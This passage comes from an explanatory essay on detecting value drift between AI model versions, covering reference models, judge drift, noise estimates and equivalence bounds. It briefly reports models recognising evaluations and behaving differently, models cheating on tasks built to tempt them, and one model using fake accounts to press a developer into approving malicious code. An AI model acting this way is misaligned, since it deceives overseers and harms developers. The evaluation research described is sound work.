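where *β* sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. For a current model *P* and a reference *Q*, adding over all possible outputs *x*,

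KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The result is zero if the two models give every output the same probability. The order of the models also matters. Suppose the reference declines a certain request 90% of the time and the current model declines it 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.51 with the current model first and 0.37 with the reference first (using natural logarithms). Most training uses the first order, which heavily penalises a model for doing what the reference would rarely do. The second order puts more weight on whether the model has stopped doing what the reference often did.

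A frozen reference restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tried updating the reference during preference optimization in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). In their "soft" version, the reference becomes a weighted blend of the current model and the old reference at every step. In the "hard" version, the current model replaces the reference after a set number of steps.

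Both versions improved the models' answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges answers to general requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained by direct preference optimization had a win rate of 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The gains were larger for one related training method and much smaller for another. For a version of Llama 3 already trained to follow instructions, the win rate rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates.

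The models with an updated reference also ended up further from the original. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this isn't inherently bad if the results improve, and they found that their models gave better answers than conventionally trained ones at the same distance from the original. This defence is fair, but it holds only if GPT-4's scores capture everything that matters about the change.

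A blended reference stays very close to the model. In the AlpacaEval tests, the new version had a weight of 0.8. If the company in the earlier example used that weight and updated its reference after every version, a steady fall of one point per update would never appear larger than 1.25 points.

Long training runs are another reason to update the reference. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and following instructions. As training went on, the penalty for distance from the reference increasingly dominated the training objective, and the model learned less from each step. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot and reset the optimizer, which tracks recent adjustments to the model. After the first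 reset, scores that had been falling began to improve again.

The final model beat the one it started from by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole training recipe, which also included new data and several changes to the method. The team reset the optimizer at the same time as the reference, so the results don't show how much the new reference contributed.

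Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested resets more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its scores on held-out competition problems began to fall, then went back to its best checkpoint and used that as the new reference. Their method mixes correct answers from the reference into the training data to keep the model from losing solutions it already had. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak scores than never replacing it. In a separate test with an ordinary distance penalty, using the original base model as the reference made performance fall rapidly.

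Their method still repaired the model when they started from a checkpoint taken after performance had fallen, but the best score was markedly lower than when they started from the peak. They also found that a stronger penalty greatly reduced KL(current || reference), while KL(reference || current) fell much more slowly. A model could therefore look close to its reference by the first measure, which is the usual one, after abandoning many of the reference's ways of solving problems.

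Each replacement of the reference changes what the distance means, so a reading of 0.1 late in training is not comparable with 0.1 at the start. It also makes the distance a less direct measure of drift from the original model.

A comparison can also use both a fixed and a moving reference. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. One reference moves with training and the other is the original pretrained model. The method includes the fixed reference because the moving one can drift away from the pretrained model and towards poor outputs that still earn high rewards. Keeping the model very close to the original makes training more stable but slows learning.

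These experiments mostly measured accuracy and answer quality, so they are weak evidence about how to keep an agent's values stable. They also used a reference that influences the model during training. A reference used only for measurement doesn't constrain the model, so a developer can update the training reference as often as they like and still measure every version against the original.

### Replacing a reference while keeping track of the original

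Even for measurement, there can be good reasons to replace the reference, or *re-anchor*. The original may no longer be available, it may turn out to have been unsound, or its abilities may be so different from the current model's that comparing the two reveals little about values. The company may also have changed the model on purpose. If it decided that the approved version refused too many harmless requests and corrected this, every later comparison with that version's refusals will include the correction, which may hide a smaller, unintended change.

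An alarm is a poor reason to change the reference. In the twenty-update example, a company that made the current version its new reference at every alarm would do so after the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth updates. Each time, it could truthfully report that the model had stayed within five points of its reference until that update, just as each Gandhi could say that he had taken only five pills.

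When there is a good reason to change the reference, the company should use both the old and the new one for a while. Suppose it adopts the version after the fifth update as its new reference and tests the next three versions against both. They will be six, seven and eight points below the old reference, and one, two and three points below the new one. The gap is five points each time, and the company can add it to later readings against the new reference to estimate the total change since approval. If the company also retests both references each time and the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the test conditions or the judge must have changed. The company should find out why before it stops using the old reference.

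Overlap lets the company see the total drift but doesn't limit it. If each new reference may be up to a distance *r* from the one it replaces, *K* replacements can move the reference up to *K* × *r* from the original, and the current model can be almost another *r* beyond that before the alarm goes off. If *r* is five points, three replacements can move the reference 15 points. The company can prevent this by also capping total movement from the original. With a cap of 12 points, it could re-anchor at 5 and at 10 but would have to reject a new reference at 15.

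The cap should come from a direct comparison with the original, especially if the company measures distance by KL divergence. The *K* × *r* rule assumes that the direct distance is never greater than the sum of the steps, which is true for scores but not for KL divergence. Suppose a model declines a certain request 90% of the time, then 70% after one update and 50% after another. With the later model as the first argument, the divergences for the two steps are 0.15 and 0.09, a total of 0.24. The divergence between the last model and the original is 0.51, more than twice that total.

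Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, propose a cap of this kind for fine-tuning. The developer sets a drift budget *δ* before training begins, then looks for the model that does best on the new task while satisfying

average KL(original model‖current model) ≤ *δ*

where the average is over a general set of prompts. The original stays the reference throughout. If each step had its own reference, they argue, the scale for measuring change would vary from step to step.

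Their experiments also show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its quality. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, which normally reasons before answering, on 300,000 science questions with only the final answers. Its distance from the original rose throughout training, while its average score on reasoning tests fell at first and never rose much above where it began. When they updated only selected layers of the network on the same kind of data, several of the resulting models improved at the new task and kept their reasoning and general abilities. A company can therefore use a cap on distance to decide when to repeat its full approval process, but it has to decide whether to accept the new version based on what has changed.

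## Keeping the standard of judgment fixed

Suppose a company's approved model scored 90 out of 100 for honesty in its original test report, and the current version scores 90 on the same questions today. If the judge has become stricter or more lenient since then, the model may have changed even though the scores match.

An AI judge can change whenever its provider updates it, as the AI reviewers in Guo's experiment did. Human judges change too, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a website where the public compares chatbots.

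### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Every model in these votes was frozen, meaning it was either a dated version that its vendor publishes as unchanging or a model with fixed, published weights. The researchers left out 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could point to a changing model.

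For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Voters often compared fourteen of the pairs in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model. Each voter has a threshold *r*, the quality that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the voter sees the two answers as having qualities *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, they reject both when

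max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

With the models fixed, rejections can become more common because *r* rises or because voters look more closely and notice more faults. Both are changes in the judge, but the answers could also get worse for an outside reason, such as harder prompts.

Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a threshold, so the researchers expected those choices to be more stable. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Allowing for chance, that share could have moved by up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 2024 data, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and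 then stayed at least four points below its starting level.

The rise in rejections can't be explained entirely by harsher newcomers replacing the early enthusiasts. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month each, and rejections within the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out harsher. Their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. The researchers' explanation is that people's standards rise as the AI systems around them improve.

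This can hide progress as well as create the appearance of decline. A model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Someone who looked only at those votes would have concluded that chatbots had barely improved.

Chen and colleagues also used the frozen models to correct for the change. Eighteen of the models had enough votes to study separately, and seventeen of those showed a significant rise in rejections, so a company tracking any one of the seventeen would have concluded that an unchanged model was getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to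 0.19. This worked because most of the shift was common to all the models, as expected if it came from the voters.

The public records contain no prompts or answers, so nobody can use them to check how voters judged an identical answer at two dates. Adjusting for the language, difficulty and other recorded features of the prompts left the rise at about 1.6 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. The settings a frozen model runs under can also change. Only eight of the forty models the researchers checked passed a strict test for stable answer length, and for pairs of those eight, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month. These pairs cover different models and periods, so the 1.16 isn't directly comparable with the original 1.71, but changed settings may account for some of the original rise.

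The voters were also people who chose to compare chatbots, and they judged overall quality. The study is strong evidence that their absolute verdicts became harsher, but it doesn't show that people have become stricter about honesty or harm, which a company would have to measure separately.

### Scoring old and new answers with old and new judges

The company can do better than compare the archived score with today's:

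1. Put the probe set to the old snapshot and the current version at the same time, with the same settings.
2. Compare the old snapshot's new answers with its archived ones. If they differ by more than repeated runs normally do, something about the conditions has changed.
3. Have both the old judge and the new judge score both versions' answers, without knowing which version wrote which.
4. Show each judge the two answers to each question side by side and ask which is better.

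The third step is easiest when the old judge is a saved AI model. Human reviewers can't return to the standards they had three years ago, but the scores they gave then can still be used. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such scores to monitor an AI judge. Before monitoring begins, the developer sets aside a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The AI judge rescores them from time to time, and since neither the items nor the human scores change, any change in the results must come from the judge. But the check covers only the kinds of answers in the collection. If a later model flatters people in a new way, the judge could become lenient towards that flattery while scoring the old items as before.

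Suppose the company gets these scores from the third step:

| | Old self's answers | New self's answers | Change according to this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| New judge | 82 | 90 | +8 |

Comparing each self's grade of itself, 90 then and 90 now, shows no change. This is the comparison the company made with its archived report. The crossed scores, 84 and 82, show that both the agent and the standard moved. The calculation can be split into two steps:

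90 − 90 = (84 − 90) + (90 − 84) = −6 + 6 = 0

The first bracket is the agent's change by the old judge's standard, and the second is the change in how the judge scores the new answers. The two happen to cancel out. Changing the judge first gives −8 for the judge and +8 for the agent, so even the direction of the agent's change depends on which judge's standard is used.

A new judge that was merely stricter would have lowered both scores, perhaps to 82 and 76, and both judges would have seen a fall of six points. The company could have added eight points to today's scores to make them comparable with the archived ones, much as Chen and colleagues did with theirs. In the actual table, the same correction would turn today's 90 into 98 and show an improvement of eight points, but that improvement would still be the new judge's opinion, expressed on the old judge's scale. A frozen reference can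 correct for a general change in strictness, but it can't resolve a disagreement about which answers are better.

Side-by-side comparison has the same limit. In this example, the old judge would probably prefer most of the old answers and the new judge most of the new ones. Side-by-side comparison is still generally better than grading for comparing versions, because it is usually more reliable when judges have become stricter or more lenient overall. A preference doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking each time for a choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. The order of the answers should also vary. In Huang's main yes-or-no test, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable lean favoured the last.

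The table can't show which judge is right, because different histories could produce the same four numbers. Perhaps the new self softens its criticism to please people, and the new judge has come to value tact over candour. Or perhaps the old self repeated a common prejudice that the old judge shared, and both the new self and the new judge have dropped it. In either case, each judge prefers the answers from its own time. A third judge would add another row, but it may have drifted too. The company will learn more by reading the answers on which the judges disagree most and asking what reasons support each verdict.

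### When people judge their own past

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients rate their own health before and after treatment. A thermometer can be checked against a known temperature, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that people rating themselves have no such external standard. They use their own, which may change during treatment.

Researchers call this *response shift*. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a systematic review, starts from a definition that Sprangers and Schwartz gave in 1999. They described three ways in which the meaning of a person's answers can change:

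- *Recalibration* is a change in the person's internal standard of measurement. After a month of severe pain, someone may describe as "moderate" what she would once have called "severe".
- *Reprioritization* is a change in how much each part of life counts. Someone who can no longer run may come to care less about sport and more about friends, and rate her life as highly as before.
- *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the person takes a concept to mean. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of psychiatric patients who had never considered bodily symptoms when they thought about depression. If they learn to count those symptoms, they may report more depression without feeling any worse.

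*Response shifting* reviewed fourteen studies that used interviews and other qualitative methods, and all of them inferred some response shift. Patients recalibrated, for example, by comparing their health with how it had been earlier or with that of people who were more ill. Reprioritization and reconceptualization often occurred together.

In the company's table, one of the new judge's scores fell and the other rose. Recalibration alone would normally move both in the same direction, so the new judge has probably changed which qualities count most or what "honest" means.

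The *then-test* is a common way to look for recalibration. After treatment, patients rate their present health and re-rate their health before treatment, so that both ratings use today's standard. Suppose a patient rated her health at 90 both before and after treatment, but now rates her earlier health at 82. Her original ratings show no change, but by her present standard she has improved by eight points. The eight-point difference between her two ratings of her health before treatment counts as recalibration.

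These are three of the four numbers in the company's table. The fourth is the old judge's score for the new self. Nobody can get it from a patient, because the person she was before treatment can't rate the life she has now. Developers can often get it for a language model by having a saved copy of the earlier version score the later version's answers.

The then-test also depends on memory. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* used the test on people who had knee ligament surgery, while acknowledging that no valid method separates a changed standard from a faulty memory. To allow for recall errors, the researchers counted a shift as meaningful only if it was at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. By that rule, the patient's eight points wouldn't count. The threshold helps with small errors, but a patient who badly wants to believe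 the operation worked may remember her knee as far worse than it was.

Some statistical methods don't rely on people's memories. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes one that predicts each patient's scores and looks for patterns over time in the differences between predicted and actual scores. It needs at least three rounds of measurement and analyses groups, so it is of limited use to one person wondering whether her standards have changed. A dated record would help her more. The woman who vowed at twenty to give away half her income can reread the reasons she wrote down at the time, though she will still judge them by her current standards.

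### Conditions that change around a frozen model

Rerunning an old snapshot works only if the same model answers under the same conditions as before. Customers who rent a model often know only its name, and providers design some names to switch to newer versions. Kaplan describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

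Customers can reduce this risk by using a *pinned* identifier, a name that the provider says will always refer to the same version. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers. All offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin. Only two published which snapshot each movable name currently pointed to.

Pinning a model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. Huang retested Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks under an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed, and found that its answers to moral dilemmas had changed. By one estimate, from eleven matched groups of questions, its preference had moved towards whichever option came last by about 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible preference. A company looking for slight drift could easily mistake a shift this small for a difference between two versions.

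Other models were steadier. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, which suggests that most of the differences were due to chance.

A provider can also edit the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. This may have happened to Grok 4 in 2025. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly the model endorsed an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim, on a scale up to 100. In October, its scores on the public website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they all fell between 70 and 75. There was no documented version change, and the average through the programming interface was 24.8 both times. Elon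 Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, later shared a post about an update to the model's hidden instructions, but xAI published no official account. Someone who tested only the programming interface would have missed the change that most users encountered.

The program that sends the questions can also affect the answers. Huang intercepted the messages sent by several command-line programs and found that Anthropic's added about 500 characters of its own text even at its minimum setting. If an update changes that text, the model receives a different prompt even when the tester types the same question.

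A company that runs saved weights on its own computers can control most of these conditions, including the hidden instructions and the program that sends the questions.

### Models that recognise a test

An old and a new model may respond differently to the same test, even under identical conditions, because one of them recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures Anthropic published from its own audits, in which investigators examined each model's internal activity for signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction.

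A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The researcher peralice put two Claude models in a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports these rates of cheating:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
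| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

The newer model cheated less in both cases, but the apparent improvement was twice as large when the models were told about the benchmark. Neither figure shows how much less Fable 5.2 would cheat in ordinary use. It may have suspected a test even without being told, in which case the 34% could be too low.

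These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate task, an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its general conduct may have improved less than its low cheating rate on tasks designed to tempt it suggests.

Experts with much better access to the models have also disagreed about this. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The problem may get worse, because AISI's *How AI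 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A company can run both snapshots with and without telling them they are being tested, as peralice did. If only the new snapshot behaves differently when told, the company shouldn't treat the difference between their test scores as a measure of value drift. It can also compare the snapshots on records of real work, where the models have less reason to suspect a test, although users' requests will also have changed over time.

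## Measuring how much difference chance alone produces

Suppose the company tests version one and version twenty under identical conditions, with the same judge and the same 30 questions about honesty, each in six wordings. Version one gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time and version twenty 86%. The company might have found a four-point difference just by testing version one twice, so it needs to know how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed.

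### Where chance differences come from

Most language models pick each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Data noise comes from using one set of questions rather than another equally good one, so repeating the same questions can't reveal it. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, a different hundred questions would typically move each score by about five points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

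The judge also adds some noise. When Kaplan had an AI judge score 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. That is very consistent, but it describes one judge with one set of instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that the usual error estimates leave out the effects of the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Collecting more answers makes the result look more precise without removing these errors. In data from Chatbot Arena, the usual margins of error contained the right value less often as the sample grew.

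Training also involves chance, because a number called the seed determines random choices such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests and another with 82%, although some of that gap was ordinary variation in the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results varied more across three training runs with different seeds than they did with any change of data or method the researchers tried.

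Whether random variation between training runs matters depends on what the company wants to conclude. If version twenty is less honest than version one, customers are getting a less honest model, even if the random seed caused the difference. But before blaming the new training data, the company should find out how much the result varies when it trains on the same data with different seeds.

### Comparing a snapshot with itself

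A *null test* compares a snapshot with itself. The tester runs the probe set on it twice and compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

Kaplan built the medical-advice experiments around this test. The experiments used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and training sets in which anywhere from none to all of the examples were harmful. There were two main sets of test questions. One covered self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks resources or powers it doesn't need, and the other covered acceptance of human oversight. Each set had 30 basic questions, which Kaplan calls stems, and each stem was worded six ways, making 180 prompts per set. A third set had 35 harmful requests with one wording each.

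Every model answered every prompt twice in each setting. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction. Kaplan calculated a 95% interval for each difference, a range that should miss the true value 5% of the time. The interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 null comparisons on self-interest, the number expected by chance, in 1 of 40 on oversight, and in none on harmful requests.

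The method comes from Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of ways to run models more efficiently. Kaplan explains that a null test works even with a biased judge because both sets of answers come from the same model. Swapping the sets changes nothing, so the expected difference must be zero. The study also ran a null test on a faster way of generating text that, in theory, leaves the probability of every output unchanged. Differences in that test exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in answer quality.

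A null test measures only the noise from whatever varies between its two runs. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen model on different rented servers, its scores differed by up to about 3 points. Two runs on one server wouldn't include that variation, so a company that tested version one last year and version twenty today could mistake a difference between servers for drift. If a model is set to choose the most probable word every time, the two runs will be almost identical and the null test will show hardly any noise, even though another set of questions might give quite different scores.

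A null test is much harder to run on a person. Someone who fills in the same questionnaire twice in a week will remember some of her first answers, so close agreement may reflect her memory more than how stable her values are.

### Pairing the answers and resampling whole questions

The company can reduce the noise by comparing the two versions question by question. Some questions are harder than others for both versions, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on the same question removes much of that shared difficulty. In symbols,

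variance of (*A* − *B*) = variance of *A* + variance of *B* − 2 × covariance of *A* and *B*

The covariance measures how much the two versions' scores rise and fall together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also reduces the variance. For a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

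Testing the reference more than once is especially useful because its errors affect every comparison. If version one scores unusually well by chance, every later version will seem to have declined. In a pilot for the study of cheaper ways to run the model, Kaplan sampled the unmodified model once per prompt and found that about half the variance in each comparison was shared with the others. With two samples per prompt, the shared part fell to about an eighth.

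The six wordings of a question need care as well. A model that flatters the user in one wording will probably do so in the other five, so 180 answers to 30 questions contain less information than answers to 180 unrelated questions. Kaplan therefore estimated the noise by resampling whole questions:

1. Draw 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keep all the wordings of each question together.
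2. Calculate the difference between the two models on the questions drawn.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Treating the wordings as independent would have understated the variance in Kaplan's data by a factor of up to three. This problem is common in published tests. Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the usual one on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

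Suppose this procedure gives the company a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured four-point fall, from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 2, so the measured fall could easily be due to chance.

### The smallest drift that a test can detect

Before running a test, the company can work out how much drift it would be likely to notice. The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. A measured difference counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of readings to pass that mark, the true drift must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so

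minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With a standard error of 3 points, the company's test can reliably detect a fall of 8.4 points or more. It would usually miss a real fall of 4 points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To halve the minimum detectable drift to 4.2 points, the company must halve the standard error to 1.5, which takes four times as many questions, or 120 instead of 30. Halving it again would take 480. Extra wordings of the original 30 questions are a poor substitute for new questions because they add little independent evidence.

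Kaplan reports these minimum detectable drifts, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice against unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The same 30 self-interest questions were three times as sensitive in the first comparison as in the last, mainly because Qwen with reasoning on gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 63% for Llama, and answers that nearly always agree vary little. But a score near the top leaves little room to detect an improvement, so Kaplan advises choosing questions on which the model's starting score isn't near either end of the scale.

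A better judge would not have reduced the noise much. In the self-interest comparisons that Kaplan broke down, the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the noise and the judge for 2% to 16%. Most of the rest came from real differences between the models that varied from question to question. This breakdown doesn't include the errors Messing describes, which would appear only if someone changed the judge or its instructions.

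Changes in rare behaviour are particularly hard to detect. According to Kaplan, distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A company that worries more about missing a dangerous change than about false alarms may want a detection rate above 80%. Raising it to 95% makes the minimum detectable drift 1.29 times as large for the same number of questions.

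### What a finding of "no change" can rule out

If the company reports "no significant change" in honesty, the test may have been too small to find a change, but readers may assume that honesty stayed the same. An *equivalence bound* shows how much drift could still be present. It is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level.

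The company's 90% interval runs from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so its equivalence bound is 8.9 points. The company can't claim that honesty changed by less than five points, although it can truthfully say that it found no significant change.

Kaplan reports that, with reasoning on, the Qwen model whose training was 75% harmful sought unneeded resources or powers 1.2 points more often than the control, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the model whose training was 25% harmful differed from the control by 4.7 points, with a bound of 9.2. Neither difference was significant, but only the first result rules out a drift of five points.

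A tolerance of five points is a judgment about how much change matters, so the company should choose it before seeing the results. Kaplan used five points as the threshold for "no effect" when planning the drift experiments but calculated the equivalence bounds only afterwards. In the study of cheaper ways to run the model, Kaplan set the tolerance beforehand, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The model passed this test when its weights were stored in a more compact 4-bit form.

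### The same model with reasoning on and off

An equivalence bound applies only to the settings of the test. The gap that Kaplan found between reasoning on and reasoning off, for example, depended on how much of the training was harmful. The self-interest drifts below are in percentage points relative to the control, and a minus sign means that the model gave fewer acceptable answers:

| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
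|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Someone who tested the model only with reasoning on would conclude that it resisted harmful training until harmful examples made up nearly all the data. With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily with the harmful share. The equivalence bound of 2.9 points at a 75% harmful share was sound for the model with reasoning on, and more questions would only have made that narrow result more certain.

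A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment on the model with 75% harmful training, the drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of it, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Many operators shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, which could expose a change that the safety test missed.

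Besides the questions, settings, scoring rule and answers, the record of a reference reading should therefore include:

- whether reasoning was on, how long it could run, and what happened to replies that ran out of space;
- the server and the software;
- separate results for each wording and each repeated run, so that others can pair and resample them;
- how much the score varied in the null test.

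For a model that can reason, Kaplan recommends taking readings with reasoning both on and off. If a company recorded only one and no longer has the old weights, it can't take the other later.

### A baseline for changes between public releases

A null test requires running the same model twice, but *The Moving Target* simulated a no-drift baseline instead. Its audit covered three generations in each of four families of open chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safety, with 200 questions from each and three prompt formats. Comparing each generation with the next gave 40 changes in score.

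The average size of these changes, ignoring direction, was 8.00 percentage points. Chance alone would also produce an average above zero, so the researchers simulated a baseline. They pooled the results of the three generations in each family to get a common success rate for each benchmark and prompt format. They then simulated scores as if every generation had that rate, and repeated this 5,000 times. The average simulated change was 2.22 points, and 99.9% of the simulations gave an average below about 3.30. The observed average was 3.60 times the simulated average.

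Some changes were very large. Qwen's accuracy on the truthfulness questions fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations, while Gemma's accuracy on a bias benchmark rose from 30.3% to 65.0%. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 changes, so a buyer couldn't assume that a newer release would score at least as well as the old one.

The baseline is only approximate because it treats all the scores as independent, although every generation answered the same questions and each model answered them in all three formats. Using the same questions across generations tends to make the true noise smaller than in the simulation, while repeating them across formats tends to make it larger. The researchers kept only totals, not individual answers, so nobody can redo the analysis with paired questions. They therefore present the ratio of 3.60 as a description of the size of the changes, not as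 a formal significance test. A later generation may also be a larger model with different training, and some of the benchmarks were simplified. The audit is good evidence that one shouldn't carry an old score over to a new release, but weaker evidence about how much the models' values changed.

### The cost of trying many references

All these calculations assume that the company makes one comparison. If it tries many references, it becomes more likely to find a "significant" difference by chance. When there is no drift, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For *k* independent comparisons,

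chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^*k*

With five comparisons this is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%.

Comparisons with several references aren't fully independent if they all use the same measurement of the current version. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. The formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in six comparisons, but the simulated rate was 19% because the comparisons shared models. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high for twenty references that share a current version, though the real risk would still be well above 5%.

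Choosing the reference with the largest gap also exaggerates the drift, and the error can be large. If the company makes twenty independent comparisons, each with a standard error of 3 points, the largest apparent fall will average about 5.6 points even when there has been no drift. Real drift would add to this error.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect in public rankings of AI models, where the leader is usually both good and lucky. On a software-engineering test with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models tied for first with 79.2%, a score they estimate was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of how much the top score was inflated ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

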